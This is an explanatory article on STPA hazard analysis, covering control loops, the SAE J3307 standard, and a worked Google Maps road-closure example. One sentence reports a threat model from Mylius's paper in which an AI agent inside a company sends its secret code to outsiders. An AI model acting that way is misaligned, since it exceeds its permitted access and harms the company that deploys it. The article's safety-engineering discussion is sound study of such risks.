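# Adapting STPA hazard analysis to software and AI systems

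## What does STPA look for?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which aims to find the causes of an accident before it happens. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with students and colleagues, including John Thomas. They intended it for large systems in which hardware, software and people depend on one another, such as aircraft, spacecraft and weapons. For example, analysts used STPA to assess the risk of an inadvertent launch before the first deployment and field test of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) reports that aviation, defence and the car industry now use STPA widely, and that process industries such as chemicals use it less.

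An analyst using STPA looks for inadequate control, whereas most older methods direct the analyst to parts that might break. Control is inadequate when a command is wrong for the circumstances or a necessary command is never given. The analyst also looks for the reasons a person or program might act that way. A broken part can be one of those reasons, but control can be inadequate even when every part works.

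### Accidents without a broken part

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the example that Leveson and Thomas (2018) use most in their handbook on STPA. The spacecraft had to slow its fall with descent engines, and its software had to shut them off at touchdown. The sensors on the landing legs that signalled touchdown were so sensitive that they also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. This noise was normal, but it was missing from the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

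It is hard to say what failed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) defines failure as a component not performing its intended function, as set out in its requirements. By this definition, both the legs and the software worked. A second computer running the same program would have made the same mistake.

Leveson came to the problem through software. In her first week on a computer science faculty, she took a call from Marion Moon, a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft who was struggling with what he called "software safety" on a torpedo project. She told him she knew nothing about it. For the next twenty years, she watched engineers apply the established techniques to software-heavy systems with little success. Around 2000, she concluded that the techniques fell short because they were based on wrong assumptions about accidents.

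Unlike a valve, a program does not wear out or stick. It carries out its instructions, and according to Leveson, most software-related losses come from instructions that rested on a wrong assumption or left out some situation. Software also has few of the physical limits that constrain the design of machinery, so people can and do write programs whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Duplicating parts is the classic remedy for breakage, but it does little against a mistaken instruction and can make matters worse. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson cites the flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software. Every software problem the testers found was in the extra code that managed the duplication.

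### Safety as a problem of control

In the same paper, Leveson set out the theory behind STPA, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). STAMP is an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and it treats safety as a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on its own, but cannot call the valve safe without knowing the plant around it, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another. Systems theorists call properties that arise only from the interaction of the parts emergent properties.

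On this view, keeping a system safe means keeping its behaviour within certain limits, and accidents happen when the controls that should enforce those limits do not enforce them. Leveson and Thomas interpret "control" broadly, to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, government regulations, insurance policies and the incentives inside a company. Component failures still count as one way of losing control. Leveson and Thomas also claim that STAMP covers every cause that the older models include. This claim is about which causes the model can represent, and a team using it can still overlook some of them.

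A companion method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), applies the same model to past accidents. Investigators use it to find out why the controls did not prevent the loss.

### Once round a control loop

The basic unit of STAMP is the feedback loop from control engineering, and a thermostat is about the simplest example. Suppose a thermostat controls the heating in the bedroom of a frail care home resident.

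The thermostat is the controller, the element that decides what to do. The heated bedroom is the controlled process. The commands "heat on" and "heat off" are control actions, and the temperature reading from a sensor is feedback. The controller contains a process model and decision logic. The process model is what the controller takes to be true of the process and its surroundings. Engineers speak of a controller's "beliefs" even when the controller is a program, and of a mental model when it is a person. A thermostat's model may be a single number, the current temperature, while air traffic control needs a model with many variables. The decision logic, or control algorithm, uses the model to choose a command, such as switching the heat on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C.

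A flaw at any point in this loop can leave the resident cold, even if every part meets its specification. Suppose the sensor hangs on a wall warmed by the winter sun. It correctly reports 22 °C, but the air around the bed is at 15 °C. Misleading feedback like this has contributed to major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there commanded a valve to move and saw an indicator showing that it had. Leveson explains that the designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved.

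Even with a well-placed sensor, the process model can be out of date. If the thermostat takes a reading once an hour to save its battery, and a carer opens the window five minutes after a reading, the stored temperature will be wrong for most of the next hour. The decision logic may also be designed for a different situation. A program written for offices might let the temperature fall to 12 °C at night because offices are empty then. Leveson gives a similar example from medicine, where the designers of implanted pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly while a doctor programmed the device, which was no longer true once doctors began to use pacemakers in children.

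A correct command can also fail to have its intended effect. A caretaker may have put the central boiler into summer mode, in which it does not respond to requests for heat, as its manual states. A second controller may also work against the first, such as a ventilation unit that opens a vent whenever the air grows stale. Such overlaps deserve attention. In a study of the steel industry that Leveson cites, 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, although these made up a small percentage of all areas. Finally, the controlled process may be beyond the controller's power. On a freezing night with the window open, a working heater at full output may not keep the room warm.

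Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, applies the same loop to the Mars Polar Lander. The feedback indicated touchdown while the spacecraft was still in the air, so the process model had it on the ground. The decision logic then issued the command to disable the engines, and the lander fell to the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. The command would have been correct a few seconds later, once the spacecraft had landed. Analysts call such a command an unsafe control action because it leads to a hazard in the context in which the controller gives it.

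Real systems contain many loops, one above another. The carer who checks the thermostat and overrides it is also a controller. The thermostat is part of what she controls, so she needs an accurate mental model of both the thermostat and the room. The manager of the home and a government inspectorate are above her. Analysts draw all of them in one diagram, called the control structure, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.

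The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why the upper levels belong in the diagram. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene to restart it. They and the plant's designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The reaction produced gas, and an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas in the reactor. In Leveson's analysis, the safety equipment worked as designed until the vessels burst. The false belief about the catalyst was a flaw in the process models of the whole organisation, and its procedures for managing change failed to correct it.

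### Losses, hazards and constraints

To call a command unsafe, an analyst has to say what harm it might do. STPA defines a loss as an outcome that the stakeholders find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas list death and injury, but also environmental pollution, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information and damage to a reputation, so STPA can also apply to software that cannot physically hurt anyone.

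A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In the care home, the loss might be that the resident falls ill from cold, and the hazard that the bedroom is below 16 °C while the resident is in it. The resident will come to no harm on most such nights, but the state is still a hazard because harm would follow on a long night with a thin blanket. Hazards must be states that the designers or operators can do something about, so the weather outside is not one. Similarly, engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control the release of radioactive material that the wind might carry to a city.

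A hazard is different from a failure. In the bedroom example, a burnt-out heater is a failure, but it creates no hazard in July because the room stays warm. The sensor on the sunlit wall creates the hazard even though nothing has failed. Leveson and Thomas warn that people trained in other methods tend to list entries such as "brake failure" as hazards, although these are only possible causes of hazards. An analyst who starts from "heater failure" may never consider the sensor's position. Reducing failures can even make a system less safe. Leveson's 2011 book describes how a stronger pressure tank bursts less often but at a higher pressure, which may cause more damage.

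A system constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard. Analysts usually write it by inverting the hazard, as in "the bedroom must stay at 16 °C or above while the resident is in it". Other constraints limit the loss if the hazard occurs anyway. If the temperature does fall below 16 °C, someone must find out and get the resident warm. Neither constraint mentions an alarm or a second heater, because naming a solution this early can keep analysts from considering a better one. After settling these definitions, analysts draw the control structure, search it for unsafe control actions and write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could arise.

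### What the older methods start from

Analysts doing a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) start from the components. They ask how each one could fail and follow the consequences up to the whole system. For the bedroom, they would list a dead sensor, a burnt-out heating element and a stuck relay. They would probably leave out a working sensor in the wrong place.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from one unwanted event, such as "bedroom too cold", and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR. An analyst can write "sensor in the sun" in one of the boxes, but Leveson objects that the method gives little help in thinking of it, so the quality of the tree depends heavily on who draws it. She also complains that many fault trees have a box marked "Software Fails", which gives a designer no information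 about what the software might do. Fault trees also have no natural place for circular causes, in which a controller's action changes the feedback that shapes its next action.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in the chemical industry, is closer to STPA. A team works through the plant's piping and wiring diagram and applies guidewords such as "more than" and "less than" to each part to find deviations such as too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. STPA also combines a diagram with guidewords, a similarity Leveson acknowledges. But the HAZOP diagram shows the physical plant and its guidewords describe physical quantities, while the STPA diagram shows commands and information. Because a HAZOP team looks for deviations from the intended design, it can also miss flaws in that design, such as a valve that closes when its designers intended but should have stayed open.

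These criticisms come from the developers of a competing method, though they also make significant concessions. Leveson wrote in 2004 that chain-of-events models work well for physical component failures and relatively simple systems. In 2026 she called HAZOP a very powerful technique that had served its industry well for sixty years, and admitted that there were very few scientific comparisons with STPA.

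The older methods can also estimate how likely failures and accidents are. Engineers can measure the rate at which relays of a given type wear out, often as a mean time between failures, and combine such rates into an estimate for a larger system. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the usual calculation with a chain of events in which moisture gets into a tank, corrosion weakens the metal, the tank ruptures under pressure and the fragments injure someone. With a probability for each step, an engineer can estimate the probability of the whole chain and judge which protection is worth its cost.

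The arithmetic is reliable only if failures are random and the analyst has understood how the events combine. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail randomly. Estimates for hardware can also be badly wrong. The manufacturer of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Failure rates are still useful for physical parts with a record of how they wear out. STPA produces scenarios and constraints without probabilities, so a manufacturer that must state how often a relay will fail still needs the older tools.

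## Is there a standard procedure for STPA?

STPA has had a formal standard since March 2025, when SAE International, an engineering society that publishes technical standards for cars and aircraft, issued it as J3307. The 42-page *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) defines the method's terms, steps and workflow, and the documents that analysts have to deliver.

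J3307 is recent, though, and earlier guides to STPA divide the work differently. Two competent teams could meet all of the standard's requirements and still disagree about where the system ends and which losses matter.

### From two steps to four

Leveson described STPA in her 2011 book, and many readers then asked for a tutorial. *An STPA Primer* (2013) was the response, a companion for people who had already read the book. In her chapter on how to do an analysis, Leveson starts with groundwork that she thinks every safety effort needs, whatever its method. The analyst decides which accidents to consider, identifies the hazards and turns them into constraints. The analyst then draws the control structure before starting the numbered steps. Step 1 is to look for unsafe control actions, and Step 2 is to look for their causes.

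Leveson did not treat even this division as strict. She wrote that an analyst could find one unsafe control action and look for its causes before finishing Step 1. She also considered the control structure to be documentation that an analyst needs before starting STPA, rather than part of the method. Analysts could record unsafe control actions in a table or another format. The Primer's chapters on security and future extensions were labelled "incomplete", and the writers planned to update the text as people gained experience.

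By 2018, Leveson and Thomas were counting the groundwork and the diagram as steps of the method. Their handbook has four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. The work changed little, because analysts following the Primer already did all of this. But the numbering changed, so "Step 1" in a paper that follows the Primer means identifying unsafe control actions, which is Step 3 in the handbook.

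The vocabulary also changed. The 2013 Primer defined an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. In their chapter on the method, Leveson and Thomas dropped the word and referred only to losses, because industries used different terms, such as "mishap" and "adverse event". The change helps with software, where someone may cause a loss deliberately. Theft of customer data, for example, would fit poorly under the 2013 definition because the thief planned it. Mylius (2025) avoided "accident" when he applied the method to an AI company in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, so that he could include deliberate misuse.

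Leveson and Thomas's handbook gives more advice on form than the Primer did. It provides a template for writing hazards and suggests grouping them if there are more than about seven to ten, but it leaves the substance to the people involved. The stakeholders choose the losses, or a regulator, a customer or management chooses for them. The analyst decides where the system ends and whether to break the hazards down into smaller ones. The handbook is meant to give direction to people starting their first real project, so it contains advice on common mistakes but no test that an analysis could formally fail.

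### A recommended practice, then a standard

An SAE task force set out to write a standard for STPA in 2018 and took seven years to produce one. Its chair, former General Motors engineer Vernacchia (2025), explains part of the delay in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307*. He admits that the task force did not at first understand how SAE distinguishes a standard from a recommended practice. The members used what they had written to publish a recommended practice, then went back to work on the standard.

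The recommended practice, J3187, came out in February 2022. The first version, SAE's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2022), offered educational material and advice for the car industry. The May 2023 revision, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), extended the advice to any industry. SAE added two appendices on the same day in September 2023. One covers interaction between people and machines, and the other covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the conditions, such as a car's camera that misses a pedestrian in fog. A third appendix covers model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep a design in linked computer models instead of text documents.

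J3307 followed on 25 March 2025, and Vernacchia announced it at an MIT workshop the next day. By his count, people from more than 47 companies had contributed. In his talk, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), he described the two documents as complementary, with J3307 covering what an analysis must include and J3187 covering how to do it.

One member of the council that oversees SAE's work on motor vehicles thought J3307 should be another recommended practice rather than a standard. Vernacchia dismisses this objection as "pure opinion". The task force answered it by pointing to J1739, SAE's standard for FMEA, on which it had modelled J3307. That precedent shows that SAE had already set requirements for a method of analysis, but not that STPA was settled enough to be made a standard.

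### What the labels mean for a buyer

The type of document matters most when one organisation asks another to do the work. Suppose a company that runs care homes wants the maker of a heating controller to carry out an STPA. The buyer could send the maker the 2018 handbook, but that is a teaching text, so if the maker skipped the loss scenarios, the buyer would have no agreed rule to cite. J3187 would give both sides advice from a committee of practitioners, but the maker could still depart from it.

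J3307 contains requirements, but nobody has to follow an SAE standard unless a customer or regulator insists. If a contract cites J3307, the contract binds the maker, and the buyer can reject an analysis that lacks a required document. SAE expects this kind of use and gives the example of a government contract that mandates STPA.

Many other standards mention STPA without being standards for it. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists about a dozen standards and guides from the car, aviation, nuclear, defence and medical industries. Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends STPA in a code of practice on cyber security and safety. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes only that engineers can build attack scenarios from STPA loss scenarios. STPA is one option in ISO 21448, on the intended functionality of road vehicles, and in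 RTCA DO-356A, on the security of aircraft systems, so an engineer can comply with either without using it.

These differences are easy to miss when the standards are cited together. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) cite DO-356A, ISO 21448 and J3307 as signs that industry increasingly recognises STPA. The standards are reasonable evidence of recognition, but a car maker that complies with ISO 21448 may never have carried out an STPA, and only J3307 sets out what a complete one must contain.

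| Document | Type | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An STPA Primer*, 2013 | Tutorial | Definitions, four types of unsafe control action, two numbered steps after groundwork | Which accidents count, the format, whether to keep the two steps apart |
| Leveson and Thomas, 2018 | Handbook | Four steps, revised definitions, templates for hazards and constraints | The losses, the system boundary, the level of detail |
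| SAE J3187, 2022, revised 2023 | Recommended practice | Agreed advice on how to apply STPA, with appendices on special topics | Whether to follow the advice |
| SAE J3307, 2025 | Standard | Terms, steps, flow of activities, required documents | The content of those documents, which depends on the system and the analyst |

### What J3307 requires

The task force kept the four steps and divided each into sub-steps. For every sub-step, J3307 gives the objectives, general activities and deliverables, and analysts must document all the deliverables. It also covers how to organise the analysis, including management support, the choice of participants and the role of the facilitator, an experienced person who guides the team. One appendix has an example of an STPA Implementation Plan, in which a team sets out how it will run and review the work.

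The SAE standard covers software. SAE lists site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, among the intended users. SAE's example is Google Maps, where the controlled process is a map made entirely of data. A standard for map engineers, defence contractors and hospital researchers cannot list the losses or controllers for each of them, so each team has to identify its own.

The earlier care home example shows how much this leaves open. One team might limit its analysis to the thermostat and the bedroom, while another might include the carer, the manager and the inspectorate. Both could produce every document on the list, but only the second would find that the manager can endanger the resident by cutting the night staff. The first team would miss this, even with a complete analysis of the system it chose, because that system leaves out the manager.

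Carlucci and colleagues accept that this happened in their own work, which applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI developer. They expect that other analysts using the same sources would have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which they think open an analyst's judgements to inspection but do not remove them. An auditor with the written record can at least see that the first team left out the manager, and ask why.

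J3307 also encourages practitioners to keep up with improvements to STPA through papers and workshops, and one of its appendices covers such improvements. Vernacchia cites Thomas's new 2024 method for building loss scenarios as an example. Two analyses that comply with J3307 may therefore use different techniques.

Published analyses of software and AI do not appear to claim conformity with J3307 so far. Mylius's paper came out in September 2025, about five months after the standard, but cites the 2018 handbook instead. Carlucci and colleagues mention J3307, but they cite the handbook when describing their procedure and do not claim to have met the standard. Researchers probably have little reason to claim conformity, because no customer demands it and the handbook is free, while SAE charges for its documents. A supplier working under contract would have a stronger reason, but might keep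 its analysis confidential.

### The case for a standard

Without a standard, almost any safety study that borrows the vocabulary can pass as STPA. Thomas and William Young, a consultant and former US Air Force officer who developed a version of STPA for security, describe an example in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026). They report on an audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an information system with serious consequences if it went wrong. The engineers were talented and highly educated, but the project was not producing what its sponsors expected. The sponsors had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause.

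The auditors examined the project's documents, interviewed the people involved and scored the work on a 70-item worksheet based on J3307. The scale ran from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Of the 68 items that applied, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1 and one scored 2. The team had used the terms of STPA but had not done most of the activities that J3307 requires.

As Thomas and Young acknowledge, J3307 came out only in March 2025, so a project several years old could not have followed it from the start. Some of the zero scores may therefore reflect requirements that were new in 2025. But activities such as identifying hazards and writing loss scenarios had been in the handbook since 2018, so a very low score still suggests that much of the method was missing.

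The auditors blamed the project's lack of an experienced facilitator, formal STPA training for its members, and an implementation plan. They argue that without the standard, the sponsors might have concluded that STPA does not work, or blamed the people doing it. The standard gave them a recognised benchmark that could also support a decision about the contract.

This is a good argument for being able to tell whether a team has carried out STPA. It is a weaker defence of the method, because the audit could not show that a compliant project would have succeeded. Thomas and Young contrast the project with one they present as a success, in which a US Air Force team took one to two weeks to apply STPA before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. But that is a very different task from a long analysis of an information system, and they give no J3307 score for it. The auditors recommend training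 and facilitators, and they have an interest in this remedy because Thomas teaches STPA and facilitates projects. For important projects, they would also require certified practitioners and a formal sign-off by a lead STPA engineer.

A standard procedure can also help a regulator compare how well two companies have dealt with the same danger. If both followed J3307, the regulator could look for the same kinds of document in each analysis, trace a constraint back to a hazard and see where a step was missing. This would make each analysis easier to audit, but comparing the results would still be difficult if the companies defined the system differently, for example if only one included its suppliers.

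### The case for waiting

STPA was still changing while the task force wrote the standard. In the five years between the Primer and the handbook, the control structure went from preparatory documentation to the second step of the method. Thomas introduced his new approach to loss scenarios a year before J3307 appeared. Fixed requirements could discourage teams from trying better methods, especially if their customers check only for the documents named in the contract. The advice in J3307 to follow new developments reduces this risk, but a cautious supplier may prefer the version an auditor already knows.

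Teams can also start to treat producing the required documents as the purpose of the work. Mylius advises keeping STPA focused on action, citing the Nimrod Review, an official inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan, for its lessons about safety cases, the structured arguments an organisation uses to try to show that a system is acceptably safe. Thomas and Young similarly warn that long spreadsheets are not enough, and they tell teams to highlight the most relevant findings for the people who can act on them. In the care home, a complete table of unsafe control actions doesn't help the resident if the sensor stays on the sunlit wall.

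Mylius thinks it would be wrong to rigorously standardise how developers apply STPA to frontier AI until analysts have worked through several different threat models, which are accounts of how a particular harm might come about. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. His paper covers one threat model, in which an AI agent inside a company sends the company's secret code to outsiders. A template based on that case would focus on files, network connections and human reviewers. It might be a poor guide to a public chatbot that gives bad medical advice, where the user acts on the answer and the company may never learn what happened.

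In the meantime, Mylius wants developers to share their analyses and work towards common terms, definitions, system boundaries and control actions. They could do this through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. He compares this to AUTOSAR, a shared framework for the electronic controllers in cars, whose adopters report that reusing standard components lowers development costs. Common boundaries would also help a regulator compare two companies, which J3307 alone cannot guarantee. But if the shared template omitted the company that supplies the computers, every developer who relied on it could overlook the same hazards.

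Mylius's argument is about how to model AI companies and their systems, so it is not really an argument against J3307. A developer could follow J3307 now and would still have to decide whether an AI agent is a controller, a controlled process or both, and whether the board of directors belongs in the diagram. He wants more experience with these questions before anyone writes rules. His case for waiting is persuasive as long as few people have analysed real AI companies with inside information, but it gives developers no reason to put off documenting the analyses they carry out.

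There is still little guidance on applying STPA to AI. In September 2025, Vernacchia reported that his task force was preparing appendices to J3187 on security engineering and medical devices, and he mentioned none on AI. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2026) broadcast an introduction to STPA in April that included systems with AI components, but this was teaching material. Researchers have proposed guidelines such as PHASE, which adapts STPA to machine learning, but these are not SAE standards.

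Carlucci and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI. They expected the field to need new standards, because even modern ones still in development, such as IEC 63187 for defence systems, did not seem to meet all its challenges. An AI developer can therefore check its hazard analysis against the requirements of J3307, but has no comparable standard for deciding which of the resulting risks it may accept.

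## How do the four common steps work on a piece of software?

The four steps in Leveson and Thomas's handbook are easiest to follow on one small program. Theo Klein, a site reliability engineer who works on Google Maps, describes a program that puts road closures on the map in *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a 2025 episode of Google's engineering podcast. When he proposed an STPA, reviewers had approved the design, but nobody had built the program yet.

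### A program that compares two files

An outside supplier sends Google a file of all the road closures in force, and later sends a newer one. The program compares the new file with the previous one. It adds to the map any closure that is only in the new file, and deletes any closure that is only in the old file.

Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, show how a program that updates a map from files of road closures can miss a closure. The first file lists closures on Interstate 95 and 14th Street, and the map shows both. The second file adds 25th Street, so the program sends a command to create that closure, but the command has no effect. Perhaps the network request fails and the program does not retry, or all three attempts fail. The third file drops Interstate 95 and still lists 25th Street. The program deletes Interstate 95 from the map but never tries 25th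 Street again, because that closure is in both the second and third files and so is not treated as new.

The mistake lasts because the program compares each new file with the previous file, not with the map. Call the set of closures in the new file N, the set in the previous file P, and the set on the map M. The program adds N − P, the closures in N but not in P, and deletes P − N. If M equals P before an update and every write succeeds, M equals N afterwards, so a correct map stays correct. But if the write for 25th Street fails, that closure is in N and missing from M. When the next file arrives, the old N becomes P. The closure is now in both files, so it is not in N − P and the program does not add it. The same thing happens with every later file until the road reopens.

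In the podcast, Klein illustrates the possible harm with a hypothetical parade in New York City. Google has known about the parade for months, but the road closure never reaches the map, so Google Maps sends drivers across the route. Traffic backs up, and the company gets a lot of bad publicity. Klein and the developers prevented this kind of failure by finding the flaw on paper and rewriting the design.

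They had to find it without knowing it was there. Each step of the method gives the analyst material for the next:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How the items link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose of the analysis | The stakeholders' goals and an outline of the system | Losses, hazards, system constraints | Hazards to losses, constraints to hazards |
| 2. Model the control structure | The constraints and whatever is known of the design | A diagram, with each controller's responsibilities and process model | Responsibilities to constraints |
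| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | The control actions in the diagram, and the hazards | Unsafe control actions, constraints on each controller | Unsafe control actions to hazards, controller constraints to unsafe control actions |
| 4. Identify loss scenarios | The unsafe control actions, and the diagram with more detail | Scenarios and the requirements that follow from them | Scenarios to unsafe control actions or hazards, requirements to scenarios |

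Analysts start the four steps in order, and Mylius describes them as sequential, but Leveson and Thomas call the method iterative and expect analysts to go back and correct earlier results. An analyst can begin Step 3 before the diagram is finished, as long as it shows one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

### Step 1: decide what must not happen

Leveson and Thomas suggest that the analyst start by listing the stakeholders, asking what each one values, and turning each value into a loss. Klein and colleagues start from the program's goal, which is to keep Google Maps up to date with all the closures the supplier reports. Some teams find it hard to state the goal. Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer who appears with Klein in Google's podcast, says people often fall silent when he asks what a system is supposed to do.

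Klein and colleagues list three losses: loss of user trust (L-1), loss of mission (L-2) and bad publicity (L-3). None of them is an injury. A city official might want to add death or injury on a closed road (L-4 in this example), because a driver sent into a parade could hit someone. The handbook advises analysts to write down any losses they deliberately exclude. Stakeholders can also rank the losses. Every later finding links back to at least one loss, so the team can use the ranking to decide which findings to deal with first.

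Next, the analyst draws the system boundary. The handbook recommends including the parts that the designers have some control over. For this program, the boundary might include the comparison of files, the software that writes closures and the map's own store of closures. The supplier, the drivers and the parade would be outside, although the supplier's file crosses the boundary as an input.

Klein and colleagues then name one hazard, H-1, which is that Google Maps is out of sync with the supplier's closures. This follows the handbook's template for a hazard, with a system (Google Maps), an unsafe condition (out of sync with the supplier's closures) and a link to losses (all three of theirs, L-1, L-2 and L-3).

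The wording of a hazard affects what the analyst looks for later. If the supplier leaves the parade out of the file, the map will still match the file and H-1 will not occur, but drivers will end up in the parade. A different illustrative hazard, "Google Maps shows a closed road as open", would make the analyst ask how far Google should rely on one supplier. Google can't control the supplier's staff, but it can check the file against a second source. H-1 fits the program's stated goal better and keeps the analysis small. A team that chooses H-1 should record that it has left out the supplier's mistakes.

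H-1 also covers a state that occurs in normal operation. The map is briefly out of sync every time a new file arrives, until the program finishes writing the changes. Leveson and Thomas warn against treating a state the system must normally be in as a hazard. Their example is "aircraft in flight", which could precede a crash but is also what an aircraft is built to do. The analyst can solve this by adding a time limit, such as "out of sync for more than five minutes". If nobody knows the right number yet, the analyst can write "TBD" (to be determined), as in the handbook's examples.

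The system constraints follow from the hazard. For illustration:

- SC-1: Google Maps must match the supplier's latest file within five minutes of its arrival [H-1].
- SC-2: If Google Maps is out of sync for longer than that, the system must detect the mismatch and correct it or alert an engineer [H-1].

The square brackets show the links. One constraint may help prevent several hazards, and one hazard may need several constraints. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) uses the same pairing for online services in general. One of its hazards is a service that delivers outdated or inaccurate data. The first constraint requires accurate and current data, and the second requires someone to notify the customer and the engineers on duty if the data is wrong.

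Besides listing causes as hazards, a common mistake at this step is to use the word "unsafe" in the hazard itself. "Google Maps is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify a condition to check. Leveson and Thomas have seen analysts who write hazards like this struggle with the later steps and miss important cases.

### Step 2: separate commands from data

Software engineers often draw a program as a data flow diagram. Here, the diagram would show data going from the supplier's file to the comparison and then to the map. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, explains that this is a poor basis for STPA because the arrows show that data moves between pieces of software, but not whether it is a command or a report, or which piece controls which. Such diagrams can also be very large. Holthaus calls an example with 33 boxes relatively simple, whereas a typical control structure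 for a Google system has 10 to 15.

The control structure for the road-closure program has four main boxes. The engineering team is at the top. It can change the software and receives alerts and status reports. The snapshot differ, one level below, compares the supplier's files, which Google calls snapshots. It sends "create road closure" and "delete road closure" commands to the road disruption processor, which makes the changes on Google Maps, the controlled process at the bottom. In the podcast, Klein simplifies this to one controller and one database. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a simple version like this and adding boxes when the analysis needs them.

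The supplier's file is an input to the differ that is neither a command nor feedback, and the handbook has a separate category for such inputs. The program reacts to the file, but Leveson and Thomas say that triggering a reaction is not enough to count as control. For example, a high temperature reading is still feedback when it causes a controller to switch on a fan. A controller makes decisions to achieve a goal, usually with some authority over what it controls. The supplier reports which roads are closed and has no authority over the map.

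To check the feedback, the analyst asks three questions about each controller. What is it responsible for? What information does it need to do that? Where does that information come from? In the handbook's example, an aircraft's brake computer must release and reapply the brakes in a skid. To do this, it has to detect the skid, which it can do from the speed of the wheels.

According to Klein, the differ is responsible for ensuring that all active closures are on Google Maps. It needs a list of the active closures, which it gets from the latest file. It also needs a list of the closures on the map, but in the original design it gets no feedback about that. It has only the previous file, which lists what should be on the map if every earlier command worked.

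The analyst can see the gap in Step 2, before considering any particular failure. Holthaus says this is common at Google. Developers usually design the command path carefully and spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. One team drew a diagram with only four boxes and immediately saw that a controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions. The data flow diagram for the road-closure program would not make the missing feedback stand out, because the data does not need to flow back from the map.

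A command arrow in a control structure means only that the sender can issue the command, not that the receiver will carry it out. The arrow labelled "create road closure", for example, means only that the differ has some way of sending that command. Leveson and Thomas stress this because one of the main purposes of the analysis is to find out what happens when a command is lost or ignored. The designers of the road-closure program had in effect assumed that commands would always be carried out, since the comparison works only if the map has applied every earlier one.

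The labels should describe what the command or feedback means. "Create road closure" is a good label. "Command" is too vague, and "HTTP request" describes how the message travels, which the analyst doesn't need until Step 4. The handbook also advises checking that every physical process in the diagram has a controller and that the controllers' responsibilities have no gaps or conflicts. Leveson and Thomas think that confusing a command with feedback, which beginners often worry about, usually does little harm. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will skip it in Step 3 but will still consider in Step 4 what happens when it is late or missing.

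### Step 3: find the unsafe commands

For each control action in the diagram, the analyst asks in which contexts it could lead to a hazard. Klein illustrates this with a butter knife, which is safe for cutting butter but dangerous in an electrical socket. If a command were dangerous in every context, engineers would not include it in the design.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action. The controller may fail to give a command that the situation requires, or give one that it should not. It may give a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop a continuing command too soon or keep it up for too long. Applied to the differ's "create road closure", the types give the following results:

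| Type | Unsafe control action | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The differ does not provide "create road closure" when the latest file lists a closure that is missing from Google Maps [H-1] | Klein and colleagues, reworded |
| Provided | UCA-2: The differ provides "create road closure" when the latest file does not list that closure [H-1] | Illustration |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The differ provides "create road closure" more than five minutes after the arrival of a file that lists a new closure [H-1] | Illustration |
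| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because the command has no duration | Illustration |

An analyst may find several unsafe control actions of one type and none of another. The second type, in which providing a command leads to a hazard, often needs more than one entry because a generally correct command can have wrong details. The handbook lists amounts that are too large or too small, and wrong directions, as cases to consider. If each closure specifies a stretch of road and a direction of travel, the differ might close only two blocks of a ten-block parade route, or close the northbound lanes when the southbound ones are shut.

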